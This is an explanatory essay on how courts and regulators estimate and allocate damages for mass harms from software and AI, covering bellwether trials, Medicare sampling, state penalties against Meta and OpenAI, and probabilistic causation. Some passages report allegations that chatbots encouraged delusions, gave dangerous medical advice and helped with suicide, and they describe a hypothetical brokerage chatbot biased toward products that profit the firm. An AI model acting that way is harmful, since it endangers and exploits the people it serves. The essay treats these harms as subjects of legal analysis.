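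Random selection removes the bias that comes from picking cases, but so few trials still give a poor estimate. In the example, a random draw of ten cases would miss all ten of the $5 million claims about nine times in ten, and the samples that missed them would average only about $76,000. In a much larger group with the same mix of claims, reaching a relative margin of error of 30 percent would take about 700 trials. Song similarly warns that if only 20 of 100 cases have merit, a random ten will include none of them 9.5 percent of the time. Sorting the cases by size first would help a lot if the fact sheets show which ones are large. Even so, Song's view that fewer than a dozen trials are "barely sufficient" to estimate the total seems optimistic when a few claims account for much of the money.

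### The social media trials in Los Angeles

The largest current test of the method concerns social media feeds, where software picks each post or video largely by predicting what will hold the user's attention. Young people and their families say that companies designed these products to be addictive and that this damaged their mental health. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, counts over 3,000 cases in a coordinated state proceeding in Los Angeles and over 3,000 more in a federal MDL.

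The first Los Angeles test trial ended in a verdict on March 25, 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., with damages of $6 million. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed, and YouTube followed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

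By early November, no other test case there had reached a verdict. The next trial, planned for July, involved a teenager from Florida. TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled, and the plaintiff then dropped the case against Meta. The trial after that was to cover Kadence, 18, from Mississippi, and Shawna, 16, from Illinois. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before it, and Meta settled on October 30 during jury selection. Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2, which ended the trial before opening statements. The terms are confidential.

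The two sides also fought over whether to try two test cases together. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer asked for a single trial, while a lawyer for Meta called them "fundamentally different cases". By the fall, the court was planning to put Kadence's and Shawna's claims before one jury. A joint trial saves money because the cases share many experts and company documents, but it makes the result less informative. Two separate juries would have given independent evidence of how jurors react to such claims. In a joint trial, one unusually harsh jury would have pushed both verdicts in the same direction, and a strong case might have helped a weak one.

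Meta's point about differences has some force. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Jurors might see that violence as another explanation for a girl's depression. Whether that explanation is correct depends on the girl, and a verdict about K.G.M. does not help to answer the question for other plaintiffs.

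The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have one verdict to cite. Multiplying $6 million by 3,000 cases gives $18 billion, but a single verdict doesn't show how much verdicts vary, so nobody can put a margin of error on that figure. It is also hard to tell whether the figure is too high or too low. Meta and Google fought K.G.M.'s case, which suggests that they thought they could win it, and the cases they settled later may have been stronger. On the other hand, Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies are settling even cases they might win because they fear a massive verdict.

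Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that test cases are supposed to show whether the other plaintiffs are likely to win and what each case is worth. When the parties settle, he said, "we still don't get the data that we need." Each company knows what it has paid, but a plaintiff whose lawyer took no part in those deals has to bargain without knowing what similar cases settled for.

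Individual plaintiffs in the federal MDL have even less to go on. Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) described the October trial as only the second with individual plaintiffs, and the first was K.G.M.'s, so none of their cases had gone to trial by then. (State attorneys general have brought separate claims, many of which Meta settled in August.)

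### The chatbot suits and Character.AI's bankruptcy

Families have brought similar suits against the makers of chatbots. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI in 2024, alleging that its app was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In early 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). No jury had heard any of these cases, so the two sides had to agree on settlement amounts without a verdict against a chatbot company to guide them.

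On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, saying it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It asked the court for permission to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the judge agrees, the buyer will not take on the lawsuits, and people with claims will have to seek payment from whatever money is left from the sale. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that the winning bidder offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and that Disney offered $20 million for a license to some of the technology. Private suits were still pending. The judge is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

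The two bids add up to less than $45 million, and the company has more than $50 million in debts. Suppose, with invented figures, that $20 million is left after paying secured lenders and bankruptcy costs, and that the remaining creditors are owed $50 million and families have claims worth $200 million. They would all get eight cents on the dollar, so a family with a $1 million claim would receive $80,000, apart from any insurance. Federal law preserves the right to a jury trial for injury and death claims even in bankruptcy, but a verdict would mainly determine the family's share of a small fund. The five families who settled earlier at least negotiated with a company that was still paying its bills. Garcia had also sued Google, and any family that can tie Google to its loss still has a defendant that can pay.

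OpenAI faces suits of the same kind. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and seven more suits followed in California's state courts that November. California's coordination procedure, which brought the social media cases together, is also available for suits like these. The chat logs are unusually good evidence of what the software told one person. But each person had a different conversation, so a test verdict that depends on one log may be a weaker guide to the next family's case than it seems.

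### Germany's leading-decision procedure

Germany has tried to stop companies from avoiding a test-case ruling by settling. Its leading-decision procedure, in force since October 31, 2024, lets the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest court for civil cases, choose one appeal out of many that raise the same legal questions. Lower courts can pause similar cases until the court answers those questions. If the parties settle or withdraw the appeal, the court can still publish its answers. The answers don't affect the parties who settled, and they don't formally bind other courts, but lower judges can be expected to follow them.

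Germany's Federal Court of Justice chose its first case on the day the law took effect. Unknown people had exploited a Facebook feature for finding friends by phone number, matched numbers to profiles, and in 2021 published data on about 533 million users, some six million of them in Germany. One user sued Meta for at least €1,000. A court in Bonn awarded him €250, and an appeals court in Cologne awarded nothing. Nobody withdrew the appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so it decided the case with an ordinary judgment on November 18, 2024. It held that losing control of personal data, even briefly, is itself damage under EU data protection law, and that users need not prove misuse or further harm. It sent the case back to Cologne and indicated that about €100 would be acceptable for the loss of control alone.

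This is close to the opposite of the UK Supreme Court's answer in Lloyd v Google, and it makes individual proof much easier, because everyone whose data leaked lost control of it in roughly the same way. One ruling produced both a legal answer and an amount of compensation that thousands of pending cases could use, whereas a jury verdict in Los Angeles gives no legal answer and only a rough amount. But the German procedure covers only questions of law, so the court could not have used it to decide whether a feed made a particular teenager ill.

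€100 each for six million people comes to €600 million, but Meta will pay far less unless most of them make a claim. For many, the time limit for claiming was due to run out at the end of 2024, six weeks after the ruling. A federation of consumer organizations brought a group action that December so that people could register and pause the time limit.

### Claims worth filing

Test trials answer most of the objections to averaging. Each plaintiff who goes to trial gets a full hearing, the company can raise every defense, and nobody else has to accept the result. In practice, though, a claimant who refuses an MDL settlement may wait years for a trial against a company that has already settled with almost everyone else. Song notes that a plaintiff cannot simply leave an MDL, whereas members of an ordinary class action for money can leave theirs. The freedom to refuse a settlement matters most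 when a claim is large enough for a lawyer to take as an individual case.

The public also learns less from the settlements than it would from trials, because a confidential settlement lacks even the finding about one person that a verdict contains. Sarah Gardner, who runs a child safety nonprofit and has long criticized Snap, told Bansal that the company settled to keep its internal documents from coming out at trial. Whatever Snap's motives, a regulator or parent who wants to know whether these feeds harm children learns little from four companies paying two teenagers undisclosed sums.

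Sharing the work in an MDL does make more claims worth bringing. If the common evidence costs $30 million, 3,000 plaintiffs can cover it for $10,000 each, which makes sense for someone whose claim may be worth $100,000. But the job applicant in the earlier example lost only $200, and the fee to file a lawsuit in federal court is about $400, so she would lose money before anyone looked at the software.

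## The case for regulators and compensation schemes

A public agency can demand the software company's records, check a sample of them and seek a penalty that covers everyone affected, even if the job applicant who lost $200 never files anything. Supporters of leaving the work to public bodies add that a legislature can authorize extrapolation, which Higginbotham thought a judge could not do alone. They also point out that many users have agreed never to join a class action.

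### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

An arbitration clause is a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Companies usually pair it with a class waiver, in which the customer gives up the right to bring or join a class action. The terms of use that OpenAI published for American users in late 2024 contained both, though new users could opt out of arbitration within 30 days.

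The US Supreme Court enforces these terms even when they leave nobody with a claim worth bringing. In 2011 it upheld AT&T's waiver against a California couple who had paid $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Two years later it ruled against merchants who accused American Express of breaking antitrust law. Their economist estimated that the necessary evidence would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, while no merchant could recover more than $38,549. Scalia wrote, over a dissent by Justice Elena Kagan, that the law protects the right to pursue a claim even if proving it isn't worth the expense.

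In the earlier example, sharing the cost of examining the software reduced the applicant's share to about $13. A class waiver would raise it back to $200,000.

Arbitration clauses bind only people who agreed to them, and a rejected applicant may have no contract with the firm whose software scored her. Minors can usually cancel their contracts. Some lawyers have also put pressure on companies by filing thousands of arbitration cases at once, since the companies often have to pay the fees. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers. But each courier had to sign up with a lawyer, and few people would do that for $200.

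A waiver signed by an individual doesn't stop a public agency from suing. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could sue to recover money for a worker who had signed an arbitration agreement, because the agency had not signed it.

### How Medicare extrapolates

Agencies already extrapolate from samples, most routinely in Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older and some disabled people. Medicare pays most bills without looking at the patient's file, and its contractors audit some providers afterwards. Since 2003, contractors have been allowed to extrapolate only if the provider has a sustained or high level of payment error, or if Medicare has tried and failed to teach the provider the rules.

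Suppose a clinic billed Medicare for 10,000 visits at $200 each. A Medicare contractor picks 100 visits at random, reviews the patients' records, and decides that Medicare should not have paid for 30 of the visits. The error rate is 30 percent and the average overpayment is $60 a visit, which comes to an estimated $600,000 for all 10,000 visits.

Under Medicare's manual, however, the contractor normally demands the lower end of a one-sided 90 percent confidence interval, which here is about $480,000. The true overpayment will exceed a figure calculated this way about nine times in ten. A small sample widens the interval and lowers the demand, which costs the government money. In Duran, the judge used the middle of a very wide range, so the bank bore half the risk of his small sample.

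The clinic can appeal the result to the contractor, then to a second contractor, an administrative judge, an appeals council and a federal court. It can offer evidence about any of the 30 patients and challenge how the contractor drew the sample. If it wins on ten of the 30 visits, the demand falls to about $300,000. Each successful challenge to a $200 visit therefore cuts the demand by roughly $18,000, which gives the clinic good reason to appeal.

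In *Chaves County Home Health v. Sullivan* (1991), home health agencies argued that the Medicare statute entitled them to a separate decision on every claim. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. disagreed, finding that the statute required individual review when Medicare first decides whether to pay but did not address later audits. The court also rejected a due process challenge, reasoning that a representative sample carries a fairly low risk of error, that the provider can rebut the result, and that the government has a strong interest in avoiding thousands of separate reviews.

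The chance to rebut can come too late, though. A Medicare contractor reviewed 43 claims from Family Rehabilitation, a Texas home health company, found errors in 93 percent of them, and demanded about $7.9 million. The company was entitled to a decision from an administrative judge within 90 days, but a backlog meant a wait of three to five years, and Medicare could start collecting in the meantime. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the company could ask a court to pause collection. The government has since cleared most of that backlog.

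As in the insurer case that Bone discussed, the money goes to a single payer, so nobody has to divide it.

### Insurers and fraud cases

The government has had more trouble extending the method to private insurers. Under Medicare Advantage, it pays insurers a monthly amount for each member, with higher payments for sicker members. Auditors check whether medical records support the diagnoses that an insurer reported. If they examine 200 of an insurer's 50,000 members and find an average overpayment of $300, the government would recover $60,000 for the sample alone, or $15 million by extrapolating to all members.

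In 2023 the Medicare agency issued a rule allowing extrapolation in these audits from the 2018 payment year onward, and expected it to recover $4.7 billion over ten years. The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge in Texas threw out the rule because the agency had changed its justification for part of the calculation between the proposed and final versions without giving the public a chance to comment. He did not hold that extrapolation itself was unlawful.

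Fraud cases are harder because the government has to prove that the provider knew its bills were false or was reckless about whether they were. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. It accused Life Care Centers of America, a nursing home chain, of billing for unnecessary therapy. The government's expert examined a random sample of 400 patient admissions from a group of 54,396 that had produced 154,621 claims. In 2014 a federal judge in Tennessee refused to rule out using the sample to prove liability for the rest, and left a jury to decide how much weight to give it. Life Care settled for $145 million in 2016, before a jury considered the sample.

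A South Carolina judge rejected sampling in a 2015 case against another nursing home company, partly because all the patients' records still existed. Reviewing them would have cost between $16.2 million and $36 million, and the plaintiffs estimated the loss at about $25 million. The appeals court declined to decide whether he was right.

### Inspecting a few and multiplying the penalty

An agency that cannot check everything can multiply the penalty for the violations it finds by the inverse of the inspection rate. If it inspects one truck in ten and fines the owner ten times the harm, the owner's expected fine is the same as if it inspected every truck and fined the owner for the harm alone.

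Jackson and Rosenberg (2007), in *A New Model of Administrative Enforcement*, proposed a simple version for companies with many possible sources of harm. The agency inspects one source at random and applies the result to all of them. In their example, a firm has five trucks, two of them unregistered, and the fine is $100 for each unregistered truck. Checking all five costs the firm $200. Under the proposal, the firm has a 40 percent chance of paying $500 and a 60 percent chance of paying nothing, which also averages $200. (A footnote in the essay describes the more general multiplier as the inverse of the chance of not being inspected. That must be a slip, because it gives the right answer only in the example there, where the chance is 50 percent.)

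The same arithmetic applies to the hiring tool in the first section, which wrongly marked down 100,000 of a million applicants. If each lost $200, the total harm is $20 million. An agency that checks 400 scores inspects one in 2,500, so it would charge 2,500 times the $200 loss, or $500,000, for each bad score it finds. On average it would find 40, for a penalty of $20 million, though the penalty would usually fall between $14 million and $26 million depending on which scores were drawn. If the agency checks only one score, the company has a 10 percent chance of owing $200 million and a 90 percent chance of owing nothing.

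The average penalty is the same either way, but not every company can pay $200 million. One with $45 million in assets would expect to lose only $4.5 million, so it would have much less reason to fix the tool. Jackson and Rosenberg would deal with this by inspecting more sources, and would also let a company buy extra inspections to reduce its risk. Abramowicz thinks few large companies would pay to have everything inspected, and that many would accept an even smaller chance of inspection with a larger multiplier. He infers that the present system makes them buy an expensive form of insurance.

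Jackson and Rosenberg were mainly thinking of pollution, because the Environmental Protection Agency inspects far fewer smokestacks than its own rules require. *A Sampling-Based System of Civil Liability* (Rosenberg, 2014) later extended random sampling to all the claims against one business or government body, even claims with nothing else in common.

Any such scheme needs a statute, and the constitutional right to a jury would still limit it. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a defendant can insist that a jury decide whether it owes a federal civil penalty, but that a judge may set the amount. In 2024 it held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to impose penalties for fraud. A lawful version might therefore have a jury decide the 400 sampled scores and a judge apply the multiplier. No court has decided whether multiplying by 2,500 only sets an amount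 or also finds the company liable for decisions the jury never saw. A company could also argue that $500,000 for a $200 loss is an excessive fine.

### Counting violations in New Mexico

State attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, sue under consumer protection laws rather than using random inspections of this kind. These laws often set a maximum penalty for each violation and usually don't require proof that any particular customer lost money. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation accusing Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children. Meta settled on August 26, 2026, and agreed to change both apps. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that the money goes to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Other outlets put the total at up to $18 billion.

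The two sides negotiated that sum, so no court had to count violations. New Mexico has taken two cases of its own against Meta to juries, which counted violations very differently.

The first trial concerned risks to children. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that the jury had to decide how many people under 18 in the state used the platform because they had not been properly told of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that the state asked for the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 207,800 monthly teenage users, a total of more than $2 billion. That total counts each teenager twice, once for each of two provisions of the law.

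The jury found 37,500 violations of each provision, about 18 percent of the number the state wanted, and awarded $375 million. One juror, Linda Payton, said the number of teenagers was a compromise (WTOP, 2026). In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm.

The state used Meta's own records to count the teenagers, but the jury had no similar data on how many people had been misled and had to guess. A survey of a few hundred randomly chosen teenagers and parents could have estimated that number with a margin of error. People asked after a scandal may overstate how cautious they would have been. Jurors negotiating a number are open to the same bias, and their number has no margin of error.

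New Mexico used estimates to show the scale of the harm. One expert estimated that 70,784 children in the state had experienced sexual abuse involving technology in 2023. She presumably applied a survey rate to the state's child population, since nobody could have counted them. The figure was evidence of a serious problem but did not set the penalty.

The second trial concerned what Meta had told Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. In September 2026 the jury found 43,899,720 violations (Hendricks 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that the jury found Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions. That is about 1.7 million violations per lie in a state of some 2.1 million people, which suggests that each lie was counted once for every user it could have reached. At $5,000 per violation, the maximum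 penalty was about $219.5 billion. In October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation.

| Rule or case | What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First New Mexico jury | One misled teenager, under each of two provisions | 75,000 | $5,000 | $375 million |
| Second New Mexico jury | Apparently one false statement to one user | 43,899,720 | About $570 | $25 billion |
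| Idaho chatbot law, from July 2027 | One breach of the act | At most 500 count | $1,000 | $500,000, or actual damages if greater |

The Idaho row comes from the state's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, which only the attorney general can enforce. Because of the cap, a chatbot company that breaks the rules 500 times faces the same penalty as one that breaks them five million times, unless the state can prove larger actual damages. To prove those damages across millions of conversations, the state would almost certainly need a sample.

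### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other customers that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and helped with suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections, parental controls and break reminders, and will keep working with experts to strengthen them.

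Florida had sued in June, seeking up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, which had more than 150 AI bills before it (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

So far the states appear to be relying on individual incidents, research and OpenAI's own disclosures rather than a random sample of conversations. Whether they need a sample depends on what counts as a violation. If each false safety claim is a separate violation for every resident who used ChatGPT, the states can count accounts, as New Mexico did with Facebook. This is difficult under Iowa's law, which allows up to $40,000 a violation but does not treat repeating the same conduct to more people as separate violations.

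If the violation is the harmful conversation itself, a state would need a sample, and probably a large one. Suppose users in one state had 50 million health conversations with a chatbot, and reviewers found four dangerous answers in a random 10,000. The estimate would be 20,000 dangerous answers and, at $10,000 each, a penalty of $200 million. But with only four found, the true total could easily be anywhere from about 5,500 to 51,000, and the penalty anywhere from $55 million to $510 million. Under Medicare's approach of demanding the low end, the state would still collect tens of millions of dollars without proving who received any particular answer.

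### Paying by table

Penalties punish a company but don't by themselves compensate the people it harmed. To do that, legislatures have sometimes set up compensation schemes that replace most of the proof with fixed rules.

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has done this in the United States since 1988. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven manufacturers out of the market, and Congress responded with a fund supported by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them must apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer. A table lists injuries for each vaccine, with time limits. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, for example, the program presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. The patient doesn't need an expert to testify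 about causation, and the program normally pays the patient's lawyer even if the claim fails.

The table covers only causation. Special masters still work out each person's medical costs and lost earnings, and award up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The program has paid out more than $5 billion, but the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. The program's own target was an average of about three and a half years. By 2014 most new claims concerned injuries not on the table, so those claimants had to prove causation individually.

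A table works best when the injury is visible and its timing narrows down the cause, as with anaphylaxis soon after an injection. It works poorly for rejected job applications, because people get rejected for many reasons and at all times.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands, by contrast, fixed the amount. From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. It often demanded back the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small paperwork mistake. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to help choose which applications to check, and the model counted a foreign nationality as a risk factor. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. As with Robodebt, the state itself had harmed many people with software.

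The government first planned to assess each parent's losses, and in 2020 it set aside about €500 million. Progress was so slow that in December 2020 the government promised a flat €30,000 to every wronged parent after a light check. Parents who applied by mid-February 2021 were to get an answer by May 1. Those who had lost more could ask for a full assessment of their file, and then apply to a committee for further damages.

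Almost 70,000 people applied, and a little over 40,000 qualified. At €30,000 each, that is about €1.3 billion. Estimates of the total cost have since passed €5 billion, ten times the original €500 million, because the government also cancelled debts, paid the children and kept assessing individual losses. The full assessment was legally due within a year, but many parents waited much longer, and some went to court just to get a decision.

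The flat payment overpaid parents who had lost €1,000 and underpaid those who had lost a house. But it was the part of the Dutch scheme that moved quickly, and parents could take it without giving up a claim for more. That is an advantage over the average awards in the asbestos plan, which were final. Still, the payment was hard to keep simple. It was large enough to attract tens of thousands of applicants who turned out not to qualify, so officials had to check every file.

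Checking claims is more expensive relative to the payment when payments are small. If verifying a $200 claim costs $50, checking a million applicants costs $50 million, on top of the $20 million that victims lost because of the biased hiring tool. A scheme for losses that small would have to pay people automatically from the company's records, with almost no checking.

### Objections to leaving it to public bodies

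An agency can become too close to the companies it oversees, which political scientists call capture, or rely too much on what those companies tell it. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported that the program was working effectively from early 2015 to early 2017. During that period Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users. Facebook paid PwC, and the FTC relied on PwC's work. Private lawyers work for a share of the winnings, which is a cruder incentive but doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

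Public bodies are also short of staff and money. The vaccine program can have no more than eight special masters, however many claims it receives. In April 2026 Iowa's attorney general asked permission to hire a private law firm for the OpenAI case in return for a share of any winnings (*Retention of Special Counsel*, 2026). Such an arrangement lets a small office take on a very large company, but it also brings back the incentives of private litigation, because a firm paid a percentage will prefer a large penalty to a strong court order that earns it nothing.

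Elections can change what an agency is willing to do. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau banned class waivers in many financial contracts, but Congress cancelled the rule within months, by a single vote in the Senate. For decades the Labor Department checked samples of federal contractors' hiring decisions for racial disparities. President Trump revoked the order behind that program in January 2025, three months before his order on disparate impact. The states can fill some of the gap, but politics affects them too. All but one of the attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Private class actions don't depend on election results, although judges do change.

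Finally, the money often doesn't reach the people who were harmed. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 over its privacy failures, and all of it went to the US Treasury. A private class action over the same events settled for $725 million, and the users who claimed received about $30 each. In 1998 tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and the states have spent only a few cents of each dollar on preventing smoking. New Mexico's $25 billion in penalties against Meta, nearly $12,000 for every resident of the state, will go to a fund for schools and not to Facebook users.

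That does not weaken Meta's reason to be more careful. A legislature could also order an agency to distribute the penalties it collects to the people affected, as the Securities and Exchange Commission sometimes does for defrauded investors. The agency would then need a way to decide who was affected.

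## Can a finding about a group show who was harmed?

Sometimes even complete records would not be enough for an agency or a court to determine whom to pay. In the brokerage chatbot example, with figures from the legal scholarship on AI class actions, a neutral chatbot would have steered 4,000 customers to the costly products that earn the firm more, and the biased one steered 5,000 to them. The biased chatbot therefore steered 1,000 people wrongly. This is a probabilistic wrong because nobody can tell which of the 5,000 they are.

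### Why rerunning may not find the victims

Experts could rerun every customer through a neutral chatbot, as in the medical scan example, but here no correct answer is likely to emerge later to show which neutral chatbot to trust. Two neutral chatbots could each recommend the costly products to 4,000 people but choose different people. The two resulting lists of 1,000 victims might barely overlap.

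Randomness in the chatbot's answers adds to the problem. Suppose the firm has 20,000 similar customers. The biased chatbot has a 25 percent chance of recommending the costly products to each of them, and a neutral one would have a 20 percent chance. If experts rerun all 20,000 through the neutral chatbot, only about 1,000 of the original 5,000 get the recommendation again. The other 4,000 look like victims. But about 3,000 of the customers who did not get the recommendation the first time now do. The bias therefore caused about 1,000 extra recommendations, and the other changes are due to chance. A second rerun would produce a different list of about 4,000 apparent victims.

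Content moderation raises the same difficulty. Imagine that a video platform's software rejects videos by Black creators 20 percent more often than similar videos by others. Human reviewers could recheck each rejected video, but that would be expensive, and they would disagree about many of them. The example loosely follows Newman v. Google, in which creators accused YouTube of racial bias. A federal judge in California dismissed that case in 2023 after the plaintiffs had six chances to state their claim. The judge thought it plausible that an algorithm could discriminate by race, but found that the plaintiffs had not come close to describing discrimination against themselves.

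### From a rate to a share

A simple formula converts a finding about the group into a probability for a member. Say an outcome would have happened B times without the faulty system, and the system multiplies its rate by R. It then happens R × B times, and the system caused R × B − B of those cases. Dividing the extra cases by all the cases gives the share that the system caused:

(R − 1)/R

For the brokerage chatbot, R is 5,000/4,000, or 1.25, and the share is 20 percent. For the rejected videos, R is 1.2 and the share is about 17 percent. For the earlier cancer-screening tool, which missed 300 cancers when a sound one would have missed 120, R is 2.5 and the share is 60 percent.

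The formula assumes that the system pushed people in only one direction. If the chatbot steered 1,500 customers toward the costly products and 500 away from them, the total would still be 5,000, but 30 percent of those customers would be victims. Without that assumption, 20 percent is the smallest share consistent with the numbers.

The share also depends on how the experts divide the group. Suppose 1,200 of the 5,000 customers have large accounts, and a neutral chatbot would have recommended the products to only 400 of them. For these customers R is 3 and the share is 67 percent. Of the other 3,800 customers, 3,600 would have received the recommendation anyway, so their share is about 5 percent. The 20 percent figure therefore applies to a customer when the court knows only that she received the recommendation. Lawyers on both sides will look for a grouping that helps their case.

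### The jump at R = 2

In an ordinary American civil case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant more likely than not caused her harm. If statistics are her only evidence, she needs a share above 50 percent, which means an R above 2. Some courts have applied this test directly. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit rejected claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects, partly because the plaintiffs' experts had not shown that it more than doubled the risk.

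The table shows how the rule applies to the chatbot, assuming that a neutral version would have recommended the costly products to 4,000 people and that each person wrongly steered lost $1,000.

| R | People who got the recommendation | Wrongly steered | Share | Real loss | Damages under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% | $1 million | Nothing |
| 1.9 | 7,600 | 3,600 | 47% | $3.6 million | Nothing |
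| 2.1 | 8,400 | 4,400 | 52% | $4.4 million | $8.4 million |
| 3 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 67% | $8 million | $12 million |

When R rises from 1.9 to 2.1, the harm grows by $800,000, but the amount the company must pay grows by $8.4 million. A company just above the threshold therefore pays almost twice the value of the harm it caused. A company whose system raises the rate of some harm by half pays nothing, however many people use the system.

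Bellwether trials would not correct this. If juries apply the rule faithfully, every customer with a 20 percent chance of having been steered loses, and a settlement based on those verdicts would pay nothing for any of the 5,000 claims. But a regulator that only wants to set a penalty can use the figure of 1,000 without naming anyone.

### Paying in proportion to the probability

Courts faced this problem long before AI, in cases about chemicals that raise the rate of a cancer people also get without exposure. In 1984 David Rosenberg proposed that the company should pay for the cases it caused, and that everyone with the disease should share the money in proportion to the probability that the chemical caused their illness. In the chatbot example, the firm would pay $1 million and each of the 5,000 customers would get $200.

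The company then pays for exactly the harm it did, at every value of R. But the 1,000 real victims each recover only a fifth of their loss, and $800,000 goes to people who would have bought the same products anyway. Opponents of averaging would object to that payment for the same reasons they object to average awards. In Dukes, though, a larger sample or a better formula might eventually have shown which of the women were harmed, whereas here such evidence may not exist.

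Small errors in R also change the total a lot. If experts estimate R at 1.25, plus or minus 0.1, the share could be from 13 to 26 percent, and the total from about $650,000 to $1.3 million. Getting even that margin would take roughly 4,000 test conversations with each chatbot. Software can run that many easily, which is one advantage AI cases have over chemical ones, where researchers must wait for people to fall ill. It would be harder to settle which neutral chatbot to use as the baseline, because R depends on that choice.

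American courts have mostly declined to adopt Rosenberg's rule for mass exposure cases, but many states accept a version of it in medical negligence. If a doctor's late diagnosis cuts a patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent, the doctor may owe damages for the lost 14 percentage points, even though the patient would probably have died anyway. Courts usually confine this "loss of chance" rule to medicine, where the doctor had taken on a duty to protect the patient's chances. A brokerage with a duty to its customers seems fairly similar to the doctor, while a firm that screens job applicants for someone else seems less so.

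### Dividing liability by market share

California's Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories in 1980. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for her cancer. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

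Market-share liability addresses uncertainty about who caused an injury. It doesn't help with the brokerage chatbot, where we know whose software it was but not whom it harmed. It might be useful when someone has suffered a clear injury from one of several AI systems and cannot tell which, for example when a stranger used one of several image generators to make a fake intimate image of her.

Sales figures would be a poor guide to responsibility in that situation, because AI systems are not made to one formula. Say system A has 60 percent of the use and produces a harmful output once in 10,000 requests, while system B has 40 percent and does so four times in 10,000. Under market-share liability, A's maker would pay 60 percent of the damages, though its system produced only about 27 percent of the harmful outputs. A court could correct for this by sampling each system's outputs to measure its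 error rate. Without that measurement, the method would not reward the more careful developer. Other states have been less willing to accept market-share liability. Illinois's Supreme Court rejected it in 1990, reasoning in part that a company should not pay for harm nobody had connected to it.

### Paying everyone who was exposed

A legislature can let people recover money simply for being subjected to a practice, so that courts need not decide who was harmed by it. Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, a company that collects a person's fingerprint or face scan without proper consent owes that person $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. The state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the person need not show any further injury.

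Setting the amount owed is difficult. In 2023 the same court held that an employer violated the law each time a worker scanned a finger, and the hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its employees more than $17 billion. The next year the legislature amended the law so that repeated scans of one person by one company count as a single violation.

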